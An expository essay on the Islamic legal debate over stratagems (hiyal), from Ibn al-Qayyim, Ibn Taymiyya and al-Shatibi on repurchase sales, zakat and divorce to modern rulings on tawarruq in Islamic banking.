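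Ibn al-Qayyim thought that anyone who accepted the doctrine of blocking the means to harm had to reject stratagems. The Quran forbids Muslims to insult idols in case the idolaters insult God in return (6:108), and it forbids women to stamp their feet so that people notice their hidden ornaments (24:31). Both acts are forbidden because of what they may lead to. Ibn al-Qayyim argued that a lawgiver who forbids even the acts that lead to a harm cannot have permitted stratagems that bring about the same harm.

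His opponents could reply that the law permits many acts that can lead to forbidden ones. People may grow grapes, although grapes can become wine. ʿUthman explains that jurists allow this because the harm is rare and the link to it indirect, since somebody still has to press the grapes and make the wine. A Shafiʿi could add that the prohibitions concerning the idols and the ornaments come from verses, while no verse forbids a man to buy back his own cloth.

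This reply does little to defend a merchant who has agreed on the repurchase beforehand. Vineyards stay lawful because they seldom lead to harm and never do so directly, whereas his two sales produce a loan every time, with no further step. If that result is a harm the law forbids, Ibn al-Qayyim's comparison is sound. But someone who thinks a merchant may keep the profit from two valid sales sees no harm in the result, and the doctrine of blocking the means gives him no reason to think otherwise.

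Blocking the means to a forbidden end can also block honest sales. A farmer with no cash may need to buy seed on credit, and a merchant who sells him seed in the spring may honestly want to buy some of it back a week later. Al-Qarafi, a thirteenth-century Maliki, wrote that jurists must open means as well as close them, because the means to a duty is itself a duty. The Malikis were willing to restrict the honest seed merchant because they believed that people often used such sales to lend at interest. That belief about merchants' behavior could be true in some markets but not others.

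### Fish, fat and a garden

The critics also cited stories from scripture in which people keep to the wording of a rule and God still punishes them. Their favorite was about a seaside town whose people were not allowed to fish on the Sabbath. According to Quran 7:163–166, the fish came in plenty on the Sabbath and stayed away on other days. The people broke the Sabbath, and God turned them into apes.

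According to Al-Faqih, the people dug pits beside the sea on Friday, the fish swam in on Saturday and could not get out, and the people collected them on Sunday. They could then claim that nobody had fished on the Sabbath.

If this is what happened, their trick closely resembles the disputed devices. But the verses say only that the people transgressed the Sabbath, and the details, including the pits, come from later explanations. A Hanafi could also argue that a pit that traps a fish on Saturday has caught it on Saturday, so the fishermen broke the rule outright. That argument would support Ibn al-Qayyim's approach, because it means judging the men by what they brought about rather than by what they did with their hands on Saturday, and he wanted jurists to judge the sale of the cloth in the same way.

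In a hadith that al-Bukhari recorded, the Prophet said that the Jews were accursed because God had forbidden them to eat animal fat, and they melted it, sold it and lived on the proceeds. They could say that they had not eaten any. The case fits Ibn al-Qayyim's argument about form, since melting the fat changed how it looked, but the sellers still profited from what God had denied them.

It is hard to draw a general rule from the hadith about fat, because a ban on eating something does not always cover the profit from selling it. Most jurists forbid eating the meat of domestic donkeys, yet people may buy and sell donkeys, which are useful for carrying things. The hadith establishes that the ban on fat did cover the profit from selling it, but a critic who wants to extend this to the ban on *riba* has to argue that the two bans are alike.

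One report condemns stratagems by name. As Sadique relates it, the Prophet warned Muslims not to do as the Jews had done and use the least of stratagems to make lawful what God had forbidden. Scholars have disputed its chain of transmission. Al-Bukhari left it out of his book on stratagems, although it would have supported his case better than almost anything he included, so he probably either did not know it or did not think it met his standard. Even if the report is genuine, al-Sarakhsi could have accepted it, because he also condemned devices that disguise a wrong and did not think his own did so.

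The story of the garden, in Quran 68:17–20, is the closest parallel to the zakat device. The garden's owners swore to gather their fruit in the morning, and God destroyed the garden while they slept. Al-Faqih explains that the poor used to pick up whatever fell at the harvest, and that the owners had agreed to harvest in the dark to keep them away. A man may pick his own fruit at any hour, so the owners used a lawful act to leave the poor with nothing, as does the man who gives his money away on the last day of the year.

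Ibn Taymiyya concluded from this that if God punished these men for withholding something that was only recommended, people who withhold what they owe have been warned. Al-Faqih himself calls the fallen fruit a right that God had given the poor, which would make the owners ordinary defaulters and undermine the comparison. Either way, the story is about punishment, so a Shafiʿi can agree that the man who gives away his dirhams deserves to be punished as the garden's owners were and still maintain that he owes no zakat.

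Ibn al-Qayyim found a better answer to the Shafiʿi in Abu Bakr's zakat instructions, which forbid people to divide combined property to avoid the tax. He argued that an owner breaks this rule if he sells part of his holding before the end of the year so that the rest falls below the minimum. He concluded that an owner who tries to escape zakat in this way still owes it.

The instructions forbid the owner to divide his property, but they do not say whether a collector who finds that he has done so should count the animals as they were before. Since these are instructions for assessing a tax, however, it would be strange to forbid the division and then let the owner keep what it saved him. This text supports the critics better than the story of the fishermen does, because it concerns Muslims, a tax they still pay, and a lawful act made wrong by its purpose.

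### Al-Shatibi and the lawgiver's aim

Al-Shatibi (d. 1388) made the argument more general. His book on legal theory, *Al-Muwafaqat*, presents the rules of Islamic law as existing to secure certain benefits, which are their purposes (*maqasid*). *La teoria de al Shatibi sobre los objetivos de la shari‘a* (2022) describes fourteenth-century legal theory as having reached a dead end, from which al-Shatibi offered a way out. The title *Al-Muwafaqat* means roughly "reconciliations" and refers to reconciling legal theory with theology.

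He defined a stratagem as an outwardly lawful act done to cancel a legal rule and outwardly turn it into another. His objection starts from the person's aim. Madiha Kihal (2022) sets out the reasoning in *Legal Stratagems according to Ibn al-Qayyim and al-Shatibi*. God laid down every rule as a means to people's benefit. People secure that benefit only if their aims agree with the lawgiver's, so an act aimed against the lawgiver's purpose is void.

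Al-Shatibi's argument gives a critic a reason to collect the 25 dirhams from the man who gives away his money at the end of the year. The law permits gifts so that people can be generous, and it imposes zakat so that the rich support the poor. To keep his money from the poor, this man gives it to a friend who will give it back, so he uses the gift against both purposes. Al-Shatibi does not have to argue that the man didn't mean his words, which was the weak point of the argument from intention.

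The principle would be far too strict if it voided every act with an unworthy motive. A man who marries a rich widow for her house has an aim that the lawgiver presumably did not have in mind, but no jurist would dissolve the marriage for that reason. Al-Shatibi can allow for this by distinguishing an aim that merely differs from the lawgiver's from one that conflicts with it. The widow's husband can enjoy the house and stay married to her, so his marriage may do everything a marriage is supposed to do. The legaliser's aim conflicts with the lawgiver's because he can't achieve it until his marriage ends.

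Ibn al-Qayyim's argument about harm and al-Shatibi's argument about aims usually lead to the same verdict, but not always. Suppose a man needs cash to repair his roof and borrows it through a repurchase sale. He grew up in a town where everybody borrows this way, and he believes that it is lawful. It is hard to say that he intended to act against the lawgiver. Ibn al-Qayyim can still object to the sale, because the debt burdens the man just as much. A Maliki also rejects the sale, but must rely on the rule against suspicious credit sales, because al-Shatibi's principle alone does not cover an innocent borrower.

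Suppose a man marries a triply divorced woman so that she can return to her first husband, but he grows fond of her and stays married to her for the rest of his life. His aim conflicted with marriage when he made the contract, so by al-Shatibi's principle the contract was void from the start and the couple should at least make a new one. A jurist who looks only at harm would have no objection to the marriage. Ibn al-Qayyim could call it void only by relying on his argument from intention.

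Kozali describes al-Shatibi's project as an ethical review of law, written in the vocabulary of legal theory. This fits his principle about aims, which a believer can apply more easily than a judge can, because a man who asks himself whether he is trying to defeat the rule he claims to follow will generally know the answer. Al-Shatibi was less confident about particular devices than his principle suggests, and classed even the legalising marriage as doubtful.

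### Can jurists know what a rule is for?

Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn al-Qayyim assumed that jurists can find out what God wanted a rule to achieve. *Imam al-Shatibi's Theory of the Higher Objectives and Intents of Islamic Law*, a study by Ahmad al-Raysuni, explains that a rule's purpose is sometimes explicit in the Quran and the hadith, and that scholars find other purposes by reasoning from the texts in their own time and place. The critics' argument is strong in the case of zakat, because Quran 9:60 lists its recipients, beginning with the poor. A device for not paying zakat therefore clearly works against its purpose.

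Other rules come without a stated reason. For example, it is not obvious why two willing traders may not exchange ten measures of poor dates for five of good ones at a fair rate. Perhaps the rule keeps people from dealings that could lead to interest, or perhaps it makes them use money so that everyone can see the price. A jurist who went only by results might allow the exchange, because an honest double sale of the kind the Prophet recommended can leave both traders with the same dates as a direct exchange would. The Hanafis could fairly say that in this case, at least, the form of the transaction determines whether it is lawful.

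Kihal holds that every rule has a benefit, whether or not the human mind can grasp it. A believer may well accept this, but it makes al-Shatibi's principle harder to apply. A jurist who does not know a rule's purpose cannot tell whether a device defeats that purpose. He might avoid the device out of caution, or he might, as a Hanafi would, keep exactly to the rule's wording, since that is all he knows of it.

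A further difficulty is that jurists don't usually exempt people from a rule when its purpose is absent. A divorced woman has to complete a waiting period before she remarries, and one obvious reason is to find out whether she is pregnant. Yet Quran 65:4 requires women who no longer menstruate to wait three months. Travellers may shorten their prayers, which spares them hardship. This applies even to a merchant who travels in comfort, but not to an exhausted porter in his home town. A Hanafi could ask why a rule's purpose should restrict a man when its wording doesn't, if that purpose can't exempt the woman or the porter from the wording.

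The critics can reasonably answer that the law uses the journey as a sign of hardship because hardship is difficult to measure and a journey is easy to recognise. Any such sign will sometimes be wrong. The comfortable merchant benefits from this by luck, and some luck of this kind is tolerable. But if he left town each day only to shorten his prayers, he would be using the sign to defeat its purpose. This answer works only where the jurists know the purpose, so it helps with travel and zakat more than with dates.

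Even when jurists know the purposes of the law, those purposes may conflict, and jurists must still decide how much weight to give each. The bar on remarriage after a third divorce discourages husbands from divorcing their wives in anger. But Islamic law also favours keeping families together, and a couple with small children who bitterly regret their divorce can argue that a legalising marriage serves that purpose. Abu Yusuf likewise put an owner's freedom to sell ahead of his neighbour's protection from strangers when he defended devices against pre-emption.

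Masʿūd (1973), in *Shatibi's Philosophy of Islamic Law*, calls al-Shatibi's idea of benefit frequently quoted, little explored and often misunderstood. A trader might worry more about which judge he will get than about misunderstanding the theory. Suppose an owner gives away his house and receives 1,000 dirhams as a gift in return. The new owner later sells the house to a third man who knows nothing of the arrangement. If the gift is valid, the third man's house is safe from any claim arising from it. If a judge decides that the gift was a disguised sale, made to defeat the neighbour, he may let the neighbour claim the house, a risk the third man could have missed even after reading every document.

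This uncertainty raises the cost of honest business, because careful buyers will pay less or stay away. A fixed ban like the Maliki one avoids much of it, since traders can learn the ban in advance. Judges who weigh the purpose of each transaction catch fewer innocent people, but they leave everyone less sure of what they own.

The Hanafis also replied that God laid down the permitted forms as well as the prohibitions, so a man who uses a sale is using something God made lawful. Quran 2:275 quotes people who said that trade was just like *riba*, and answers that God has permitted trade and forbidden *riba*. On a Hanafi reading, these people made Ibn al-Qayyim's mistake in reverse. They saw that trade and *riba* produced similar profits and concluded that the difference in form did not matter.

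Ordinary credit sales strengthen this reply. All four schools let a merchant ask 1,000 dirhams for a bale of cloth in cash and 1,100 if the customer pays in a year. A tailor who buys the cloth on credit to make coats pays 100 dirhams for the extra time, as a borrower does. If the harm of *riba* were only that people pay more because they pay later, the law would have to forbid the tailor's purchase too.

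Ibn al-Qayyim therefore needs a narrower account of the harm. He could say that it consists in paying more money later for less money now, when nothing else has really changed hands. The tailor's purchase is then acceptable, because he has cloth to sew. Selling the bale straight back to the merchant is not, because the cloth has only passed between the two men. It is harder to judge a buyer who carries the bale across the market and sells it to a stranger for whatever he can get. He has owned real goods and risked a bad price, but he still ends the day with cash and a larger debt. Selling to a stranger removes most of the harm if the harm lies in the pretence of a sale, but none of it if the harm lies in the debt.

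## Lawful ways out, and changing the rule instead

People who gave up the condemned stratagems still had tenants who would not leave and debts they could not prove, and some men had sworn oaths of divorce in anger. For tenants and debts, *Iʿlam al-muwaqqiʿin* lists many stratagems that Ibn al-Qayyim considered lawful. On divorce, he followed Ibn Taymiyya, who argued that jurists had misread the rules and that most couples would not need a stratagem if the rules were read correctly.

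### Sorting devices by means and end

Ibn al-Qayyim conceded much of al-Sarakhsi's opening argument. He wrote that, in the ordinary sense of the word, every lawful contract is a stratagem for obtaining what it provides, and even eating is a stratagem. A stratagem in this sense can be anything from obligatory to forbidden.

Mustafa Ibrahim, in *Stratagems in Islamic Law, Their Divisions and Their Legality*, thinks al-Sarakhsi uses the word "stratagem" too broadly. A buyer who pays the price and takes the goods shows no cunning, because God established sale for that purpose. Sadique likewise observes that people don't normally call a plain sale or lease a stratagem. The cases worth classifying are those in which someone uses a legal act for a less obvious purpose.

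Ibn al-Qayyim sorted legal stratagems by judging the means and the end separately. A stratagem with a forbidden end is itself forbidden, even if the means are innocent. Travel is lawful, for example, but not for a man who sets out to rob other travellers. He said the same of people who use a marriage, a sale or a gift to reach something that God has forbidden, including those who use the legalising marriage and the repurchase sale.

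A rightful end does not excuse a forbidden means either. Suppose a debtor falsely denies owing 500 dirhams, and the creditor, who has no witnesses, finds two men to swear falsely that they saw the loan. Ibn al-Qayyim held that the creditor sins by using false testimony, though not by wanting the money he is owed.

The remaining category is lawful means used for a rightful end. Often the means is a contract used for its usual purpose. In other cases a person uses a contract meant for a different purpose, and Sadique explains that jurists generally accept this as long as the two purposes do not contradict each other. His example is indirect speech, in which a man keeps a secret without lying by choosing words that are true in one sense.

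Ibrahim describes a device that fails on both counts. A wife does not want to travel with her husband, and the law as he states it forbids her to stay behind without her husband's permission. She therefore acknowledges a debt to another man, and the judge forbids her to leave until she has paid it. If there is no such debt, she has lied to the court to defeat a right that the law gives her husband. Al-Sarakhsi would have rejected this as readily as Ibn al-Qayyim.

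### Four devices that Ibn al-Qayyim approved

A landlord may fear that his tenant will go abroad and that the tenant's family will refuse to give up the house when the lease ends because they are not parties to it. Ibn al-Qayyim advised such a landlord to lease the house to the wife and have the husband guarantee its return, or the other way round. Whichever of them is at home must then hand it over. This is a slightly unusual use of a guarantee, which normally secures the payment of a debt, but the landlord gets only his own house back at the agreed time.

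If the landlord expects the tenant himself to overstay, the lease can set a charge for each day after the term ends. A house that rents for thirty dirhams a month might then cost five dirhams a day. The tenant knows the price before he signs and can avoid it by leaving on time. A strict jurist might object that the higher rate is really a penalty, but a landlord may ask what rent he likes for a new period, and the tenant gets another day in the house for his five dirhams.

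Ibn al-Qayyim, though a fierce critic of the Hanafi books, also recommended a device that the leading Hanafi commentator al-Sarakhsi had taught to tenants who do building work for their landlords. The tenant prepays the rent, and the landlord hands it back for the tenant to spend on the house. Both jurists recommended this so that a court would believe the tenant about the cost of the work.

The fourth device is for a dying man who owes money to one of his heirs. Jurists were suspicious when a man in his last illness acknowledged a debt to an heir, because he might be trying to give that heir more than the fixed share. If a father really owes his son 500 dirhams for a loan nobody witnessed, and acknowledges the debt during his last illness, the other heirs can have the acknowledgment set aside.

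Ibn al-Qayyim's solution is for the father to repay the 500 dirhams in private. The son then buys something worth 500 from him, such as a horse, and pays with the same coins. The son now has the horse and a sale he can prove, and the coins are back in the estate. The other heirs have lost a horse worth 500 dirhams, the same amount they would have lost if the son could have proved the debt.

This device resembles the ones Ibn al-Qayyim condemned. The money goes in a circle, the sale hides another transaction, and the two men keep its real purpose from people it affects. If the father had owed his son nothing, the same steps would have robbed the other heirs of 500 dirhams, and the witnesses to the sale would have seen no difference. The device is lawful because the debt exists, which is a fact outside the contract. A judge who rejected every circular payment would stop the fraud but also leave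 the honest son unpaid.

### The test, and what al-Sarakhsi would have said

These approvals imply a test in which the means and the end must both be lawful and nobody may lose a right. Sadique takes almost the same test from a modern Egyptian fatwa, which requires the means to respect the rights of God as well as those of people. Including God's rights matters for zakat, because a man who gives his money away on the last day of the year has taken nothing from any particular poor person.

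Al-Sarakhsi approves of stratagems that escape the forbidden and disapproves of those that destroy another person's right, which is nearly the same as this test. Both tests allow the tenant's circular payment, because the tenant gets credit only for money he has spent and the landlord loses only the chance to deny that he spent it.

They are harder to apply to the guarantor's device in *al-Makharij fi al-hiyal*. Suppose a tenant owes 1,000 dirhams in rent and the landlord would accept 600 to settle. The questioner in the book wants the guarantor to recover from the tenant both what he pays and what the landlord has waived. The book's answer is that the guarantor should pay in gold. The landlord takes gold worth 600 dirhams and counts it as 1,000, and the guarantor collects the full 1,000 in silver from the tenant. The book allows the same device for guarantors of other debts, such as a dower.

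A Hanafi can say that nobody has lost a right, since the tenant already owed 1,000 dirhams. But the landlord was willing to forgive 400 of them, and without the gold the tenant would presumably have received that discount. The guarantor has also paid out the value of 600 dirhams and got back 1,000, which looks very much like a profit on a loan. Ibn al-Qayyim had good reason to refuse it on those grounds, without needing a different test. He and the Hanafis would simply have disagreed about whether the 400 dirhams was a lawful gain.

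Little disagreement remains over most devices involving leases, guarantees and the proof of debts. Ibrahim quotes the Hanafi al-Hamawi, who defined a stratagem as a lawful escape for someone in a religious difficulty, so called because it takes skill to find. That definition would also fit Ibn al-Qayyim's own list.

Al-Shaybani and Ibn al-Qayyim still disagree about the zakat device, though both would have told the owner not to make the year-end gift. If he made it anyway, al-Shaybani would have held that he owed no tax, while Ibn al-Qayyim would have demanded the 25 dirhams. On *riba*, al-Shaybani reportedly disallowed the plain repurchase sale, as Ibn al-Qayyim did, but the books of stratagems contain variants that Ibn al-Qayyim would have rejected. Only a few devices are in dispute, but they include those involving the most money.

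### Did the pupil soften his teacher's view?

Sadique writes that Ibn al-Qayyim's acceptance of some stratagems "could mark" a significant divergence from Ibn Taymiyya, whose treatise on legalising marriage, Sadique says, rejects stratagems in general. His note to the sentence cites two volumes of Ibn Taymiyya's collected fatwas, not the treatise itself.

Ibn Taymiyya's definition makes a stratagem good or ugly depending on its aim, which counts against the claim that he condemned all stratagems. He also used the word in a narrower sense, for a display of something good that conceals its opposite. Every stratagem in this sense is bad by definition, so a reader who met only this sense would naturally conclude that he condemned them all. Ibn al-Qayyim also used both senses, one in his attack on stratagems and the other in his list of lawful devices.

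The two men also wrote for different purposes. Ibn Taymiyya was attacking one kind of marriage and the arguments for it, so he had no reason to explain how a landlord might recover his house. Ibn al-Qayyim was writing for muftis, who would have to answer that landlord. His long list of lawful ways out adds to his teacher's work, and Ibn Taymiyya might have rejected an item or two, but the evidence does not show that he would have rejected the principle behind it.

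### Counting three divorces as one

Ibn Taymiyya held that if a husband pronounces three divorces at once, only one takes effect. This was a more radical step than sorting good devices from bad.

Suppose a husband shouts at his wife that she is divorced three times and regrets it by evening. Under the prevailing view, this counts as three divorces, so the couple might be tempted to arrange a legalising marriage to another man. Ibn Taymiyya counts it as only one. The husband may therefore take his wife back during her waiting period, or marry her again under a new contract once it has ended, without her marrying anyone else first.

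The bar in Quran 2:230 still applies under this ruling. If a husband divorces his wife three times, taking her back after each of the first two, she is forbidden to him, and Ibn Taymiyya would not let him use a legaliser to remarry her. But such a man has had two chances to reconsider. The rule still discourages careless divorce, without forbidding a wife to every man who loses his temper once.

His best evidence was a report from Ibn ʿAbbas, the Prophet's cousin, in Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj's hadith collection, one of the two most respected. According to the report, three divorces counted as one in the Prophet's lifetime, under Abu Bakr, and for the first two years of ʿUmar's caliphate. ʿUmar then said that people were rushing a matter in which they had been given time, and decided to hold them to all three.

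Some defenders of the prevailing rule suggested that early husbands who repeated the words had only meant to emphasise a single divorce, and that ʿUmar stopped assuming this when people became less honest. Ibn ʿAbbas also reportedly ruled that three divorces counted as three. It would be odd for him to ignore a practice of the Prophet that he himself had reported. He may have been following ʿUmar's policy, but the conflict makes his report less decisive than Ibn Taymiyya needed.

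### Paying for a broken oath

Ibn Taymiyya's ruling on divorce oaths depends on the husband's intention. *The difference between divorce and oath* (Al-Amari, 2022) describes his view that a man who swears by divorce to urge or prevent some act, without intending to divorce, has not divorced his wife when the condition comes about. He has broken an oath, for which the Quran already provides a remedy (5:89). He must feed or clothe ten poor people or free a slave, or fast for three days if he cannot afford any of these.

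So the man who swore never to speak to his brother can speak to him, feed ten poor people and stay married. He does not need to divorce his wife by *khulʿ* and marry her again, a device that would use up one of his three divorces.

The ruling does not cover every conditional divorce. If a husband says that his wife is divorced if she commits adultery, and he would want to divorce her in that case, the divorce takes effect if she commits it. Ibn Taymiyya distinguished this man from one who dreads the divorce and mentions it only to strengthen his resolve.

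Ibn Taymiyya drew a good analogy between such oaths and vows made in anger. An angry man may say, "If I speak to my brother, I owe God a pilgrimage." Al-Shafiʿi and Ahmad ibn Hanbal both let him expiate his words as an oath instead of making the pilgrimage, because he was not trying to promise God anything. Ibn Taymiyya asked why the rule should be harsher when the same man says that his wife is divorced if he speaks to his brother.

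A critic could reply with the hadith that makes divorce binding even in jest, since the joker doesn't want a divorce either. Ibn Taymiyya would have to answer that the joker pronounces a divorce, while the other man swears an oath that mentions one. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends heavily on what a husband says he meant. A wife who would welcome the divorce may well doubt that he was only swearing an oath.

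### The case against Ibn Taymiyya, and his reply

These questions affected many households. According to its publisher, Rapoport's *Marriage, Money and Divorce in Medieval Islamic Society* (2005) finds high rates of divorce in medieval Islamic societies. One chapter grew out of an earlier study of Ibn Taymiyya on divorce oaths. Ibn Taymiyya also disagreed with most jurists about divorces that men pronounce when drunk or angry.

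The authorities took Ibn Taymiyya's fatwas on divorce seriously. The sultan banned them in 1318, and a prison term followed. These penalties do not make him a lifelong enemy of the state, and Caterina Bori (2009) argues that scholars should reconsider the common idea that he was at odds with the Mamluk authorities. Kihal records that Ibn al-Qayyim clashed with the judges for teaching that three divorces in one utterance count as one.

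The judges had a serious objection to Ibn Taymiyya telling couples to rely on his own reading, when the leading jurists of all four schools held that a triple divorce takes effect. If he was wrong, those couples were living in sin while believing themselves married. Couples who used a legalising marriage at least had some established jurists on their side. In the judges' view, he had replaced a formal evasion with something worse, a departure from settled law.

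He replied that the law was not settled. He accepted only the consensus of the Prophet's companions as binding, since nobody could verify what all the scholars of a later age had thought. His opponents said that the companions had accepted ʿUmar's decision. But if Ibn ʿAbbas's report is sound, the companions had accepted the opposite rule earlier, including during the Prophet's lifetime.

Ibn al-Qayyim could depart from ʿUmar's decision without calling him wrong, because he regarded it as a penalty that the caliph had imposed on hasty husbands for the public good. The penalty worked while there was no easy escape from it, and ʿUmar had reportedly threatened to stone legalisers. By the fourteenth century, legalising marriage had become a trade, and the penalty was driving couples into a practice that the Prophet had cursed. Ibn al-Qayyim therefore concluded that muftis should return to the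 original rule and put the legalisers out of business.

This argument answers the charge of evasion fairly well. A couple who use a stratagem leave the rule in place and evade it, whereas Ibn Taymiyya openly stated what he thought the rule was and applied it to everyone, including husbands who knew nothing of stratagems. Other jurists could examine his evidence, and most rejected it.

Ibn Taymiyya's argument was weaker on the risk to the couple. He maintained that on general questions of law no judge may force his opinion on someone who disagrees, and that scholars should fight such disputes with evidence alone. But a judge must still decide particular cases. Suppose a husband follows Ibn Taymiyya's fatwa, takes his wife back after a triple divorce and dies ten years later. His brothers tell a Shafiʿi judge about the divorce, and the judge rules that she was not his wife and inherits nothing.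 A legalising marriage would have protected her better in that court, provided the contract did not mention its purpose.

Ibn Taymiyya dealt with at least one commercial device in the same way. Most jurists prohibited leasing an orchard for its fruit because they regarded this as selling fruit that did not yet exist. Growers got around the ban with two contracts. In one, the tenant leased the bare ground for a sum that really covered the fruit. In the other, the owner engaged him to tend the trees in return for almost the whole crop, keeping perhaps one part in a thousand. Ibn Taymiyya allowed the orchard lease itself, which made the second contract unnecessary.

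He could do this because he thought jurists had misunderstood the ban on selling future crops, but he did not think they had misunderstood the ban on interest. A man who needed 1,000 dirhams could ask for a free loan, or sell next year's wheat in advance under the contract called *salam*, in which the buyer pays at once for goods he will receive later. If nobody would lend to him without interest and he had no wheat to sell, neither Ibn Taymiyya nor Ibn al-Qayyim would relax the ban on interest for him.

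## The same dispute in Islamic banking

Someone who needs cash today and has no crop to sell in advance can go to an Islamic bank. The bank may not lend to him at interest, but it can offer him *tawarruq*, in which he buys goods on credit and sells them to a third party for cash. This differs from the repurchase sale, in which he sells the goods back to the merchant he bought them from.

In simple tawarruq, a man buys a bale of cloth from a merchant for 1,100 dirhams, due in a year, and sells it to a stranger for perhaps 950 dirhams in cash. The merchant has no part in the second sale and may not know about it.

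Most jurists have allowed tawarruq, according to the Accounting and Auditing Organization for Islamic Financial Institutions (AAOIFI), which sets standards for Islamic banks. The appendix to its Standard 30, reproduced in IslamicMarkets' *Monetization (Tawarruq)*, names only Ibn Taymiyya and Ibn al-Qayyim as exceptions. They considered tawarruq forbidden or at least objectionable, but did not persuade their own Hanbali school, whose later law books the appendix cites in favour of it. The appendix also mentions a report that ʿAʾisha, who condemned the resale of the slave to the first owner, used tawarruq herself.

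Their refusal makes sense if the harm of *riba* lies in the debt, since the man pays nearly 16% for his 950 dirhams, compared with 10% in the repurchase sale. The argument from intention is weaker here, because the stranger really wants the cloth and the merchant has made an ordinary credit sale.

### When the bank arranges both sales

Few bank customers know how to sell a load of metal. In organised tawarruq, the bank does it for them. The Islamic Finance Consultative Group's *Applying IFRS to examples of linked transactions* (2018), a discussion paper on accounting, gives an example drawn mainly from Malaysian practice:

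1. The bank buys aluminium on the London Metal Exchange for $1,000,000, which is worth 3,000,000 in the customer's currency.
2. The bank sells the aluminium to the customer on credit for 3,351,000. He will pay 9,750 a month for three years and then a final 3,000,000.
3. The bank, now acting as the customer's agent, sells the aluminium on the exchange for $998,500. The dollar has also slipped slightly, so the customer receives 2,990,508.

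The bank's profit of 351,000 is what it would earn by lending 3,000,000 for three years at 3.9% a year. The table compares the example with an open loan at that rate and with a repurchase sale in which the bank buys the metal back for the price it originally paid.

| | Loan at 3.9% | Repurchase sale | Organised tawarruq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer receives at the start | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 2,990,508 |
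| Customer pays over three years | 3,351,000 | 3,351,000 | 3,351,000 |
| Bank's profit | 351,000 | 351,000 | 351,000 |
| Who has the metal afterwards | There is no metal | The bank | An outside buyer |

The customer does slightly worse with tawarruq than with the loan because he loses 9,492 on the resale, which raises his real cost to about 4% a year. On another day, the metal's price might have risen and left him a small gain. The bank has already fixed its price, so the customer alone bears the market risk and the bank is as safe as an ordinary lender.

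The Islamic Finance Consultative Group's paper concludes that the bank should report these deals as a financial asset that earns 3.9%, not as sales of aluminium. The bank holds title only for a moment, and it picks aluminium because the market is large and would switch to another commodity if that market shrank. Accountants look for the economic substance of a deal, so this conclusion does not decide whether the sales are valid in Islamic law. A Shafiʿi could accept the accounting and still enforce both contracts.

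Banks have been fairly open that the purpose is to provide the customer with cash. *Organised tawarruq in Islamic law* (2007) quotes the National Commercial Bank, which told customers that they would buy commodities from it on credit and sell them for cash, and that it would help them get the proceeds into their accounts quickly. A customer can ask for the goods instead, but someone raising money for a hospital bill is unlikely to do so. Under Standard Chartered's terms for one personal financing product, the customer has to telephone by 3 pm on the day of the purchase and pay for the delivery.

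### How modern bodies have ruled

The Islamic Fiqh Academy of the Muslim World League, a council of jurists, first approved tawarruq on the sole condition that it did not turn into a repurchase sale. In December 2003 it ruled against the version banks were offering. It objected mainly to the bank's promise to sell the goods for the customer, which it thought made tawarruq similar to the repurchase sale.

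AAOIFI followed this ruling in Standard 30, which it issued in November 2006. According to the text in IslamicMarkets, the goods must exist and the bank must own them before it sells them. The customer must be able to take delivery, and must then sell the goods himself or through his own agent. The bank may not act as his selling agent or find him one, except where regulations let him sell only through the bank. The goods may not go back to the original seller, by agreement or by custom. The third step of the aluminium deal would breach this standard unless the exception applied.

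AAOIFI also wanted banks to use tawarruq sparingly. Its standard says tawarruq is "not a mode of investment or financing" and lets a bank raise money for itself this way only if a cash shortage threatens its operations. For customers, the appendix reserves tawarruq for cases that partnerships, leases and other contracts cannot handle, and adds that it may help people pay off old interest-bearing debts. Within these limits, AAOIFI calls tawarruq an "exit" from *riba* and the repurchase sale a "trick" for practising it, whereas the early Hanafis had used both words for the same devices.

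A second council of jurists, belonging to the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, considered the matter in Sharjah in April 2009. Its Resolution 179, which the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Essence and Types of Tawaruq (Fiqh Compliant vs Bank Structured)* (2009) gives in full, permits a person to buy goods on credit and sell them to someone else for cash. It prohibits the organised form, in which the financier arranges the resale, and the inverse form, in which the bank seeks the cash. In the inverse form, a saver might buy metal for 10,000 in cash and sell it to his bank for 10,300 due in a year, earning the equivalent of 3% interest on a deposit.

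The Academy's reason was that the financier and the customer collude in "a trick" to exchange cash now for a larger debt later, and it specified that the collusion could be "explicit, implicit or customary". The word "customary" matters most because a bank can truthfully say that its contract leaves the customer free to keep his aluminium, even if practically every customer lets the bank sell it. In that case the sale becomes a term of the contract by custom, as it would under the Majalla's rule on custom. The Academy therefore did not need to ask what any particular customer was thinking.

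The practice continued after the resolution. *Tawarruq resolution raises many questions* (Parker, 2009) reported that bankers welcomed the resolution in principle, but some asked whether it covered "commodity murabaha", another name for modern tawarruq. By August, according to Zawya (2009), a large Islamic bank in Malaysia had launched a tawarruq product that used mobile phone airtime as the goods, and a prominent Gulf advisory firm had issued a fatwa declaring organised tawarruq lawful.

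Malaysia's central bank permits organised tawarruq and regulates it closely. Bank Negara Malaysia's *Tawarruq* (2015), a policy document with legal force, requires at least three parties and forbids the first seller to buy the goods back. The goods cannot be gold, silver or currency, but they can be airtime vouchers or palm oil kept undivided in a storage tank, with a record of each owner's share. The customer must have the right to take delivery, and the contract may not oblige him to resell.

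However, the policy lets the bank act as the customer's agent, even for both sales. The bank may buy goods from itself on his behalf and then sell them for him to a third party, so he only has to deal with the bank. The policy also allows the reverse arrangement for deposits, the inverse tawarruq that the Academy prohibited. In June 2024 the central bank issued rules for short-term funding between Islamic banks that cover a form of commodity murabaha backed by collateral. Skrine's *Bank Negara issues Policy Document on Islamic Collateralised Funding* (2024) gives 30 June 2025 as their effective date.

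Malaysia's central bank and the Academy disagree much as the medieval schools did. The central bank examines each contract separately to make sure that none requires a resale, much as a Shafiʿi checks a marriage contract for an improper term. The Academy considers what the contracts do together. AAOIFI is closer to the Academy, but its ban on the bank acting as the customer's agent is also a rule about form. A customer who hires his own broker to sell the aluminium a minute after buying it complies with that ban, but he ends up with the same cash and debt as if the bank had sold it for him.

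### Profit without liability

Some critics think tawarruq is only the most obvious stratagem in Islamic banking. Habil (2007), then head of the legal division at Abu Dhabi Islamic Bank, argued in *The Tension between Legal Values and Formalism in Contemporary Islamic Finance* that stratagems dominate the whole industry. In his view, an Islamic bank provides finance while presenting itself as a trader, a manufacturer or a landlord.

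Habil pointed to three signs of this disguise. The bank makes arrangements with third parties in advance, since it acquires goods only after a customer has asked for them. Its real intention is to extend credit. It also uses more contracts, so a lease that finances a purchase needs at least four agreements, while a simple lease needs one. Habil added that banks always set their profits by the money-market interest rate. This point is weaker, because any merchant who sells on credit has to consider what else he could earn with the money.

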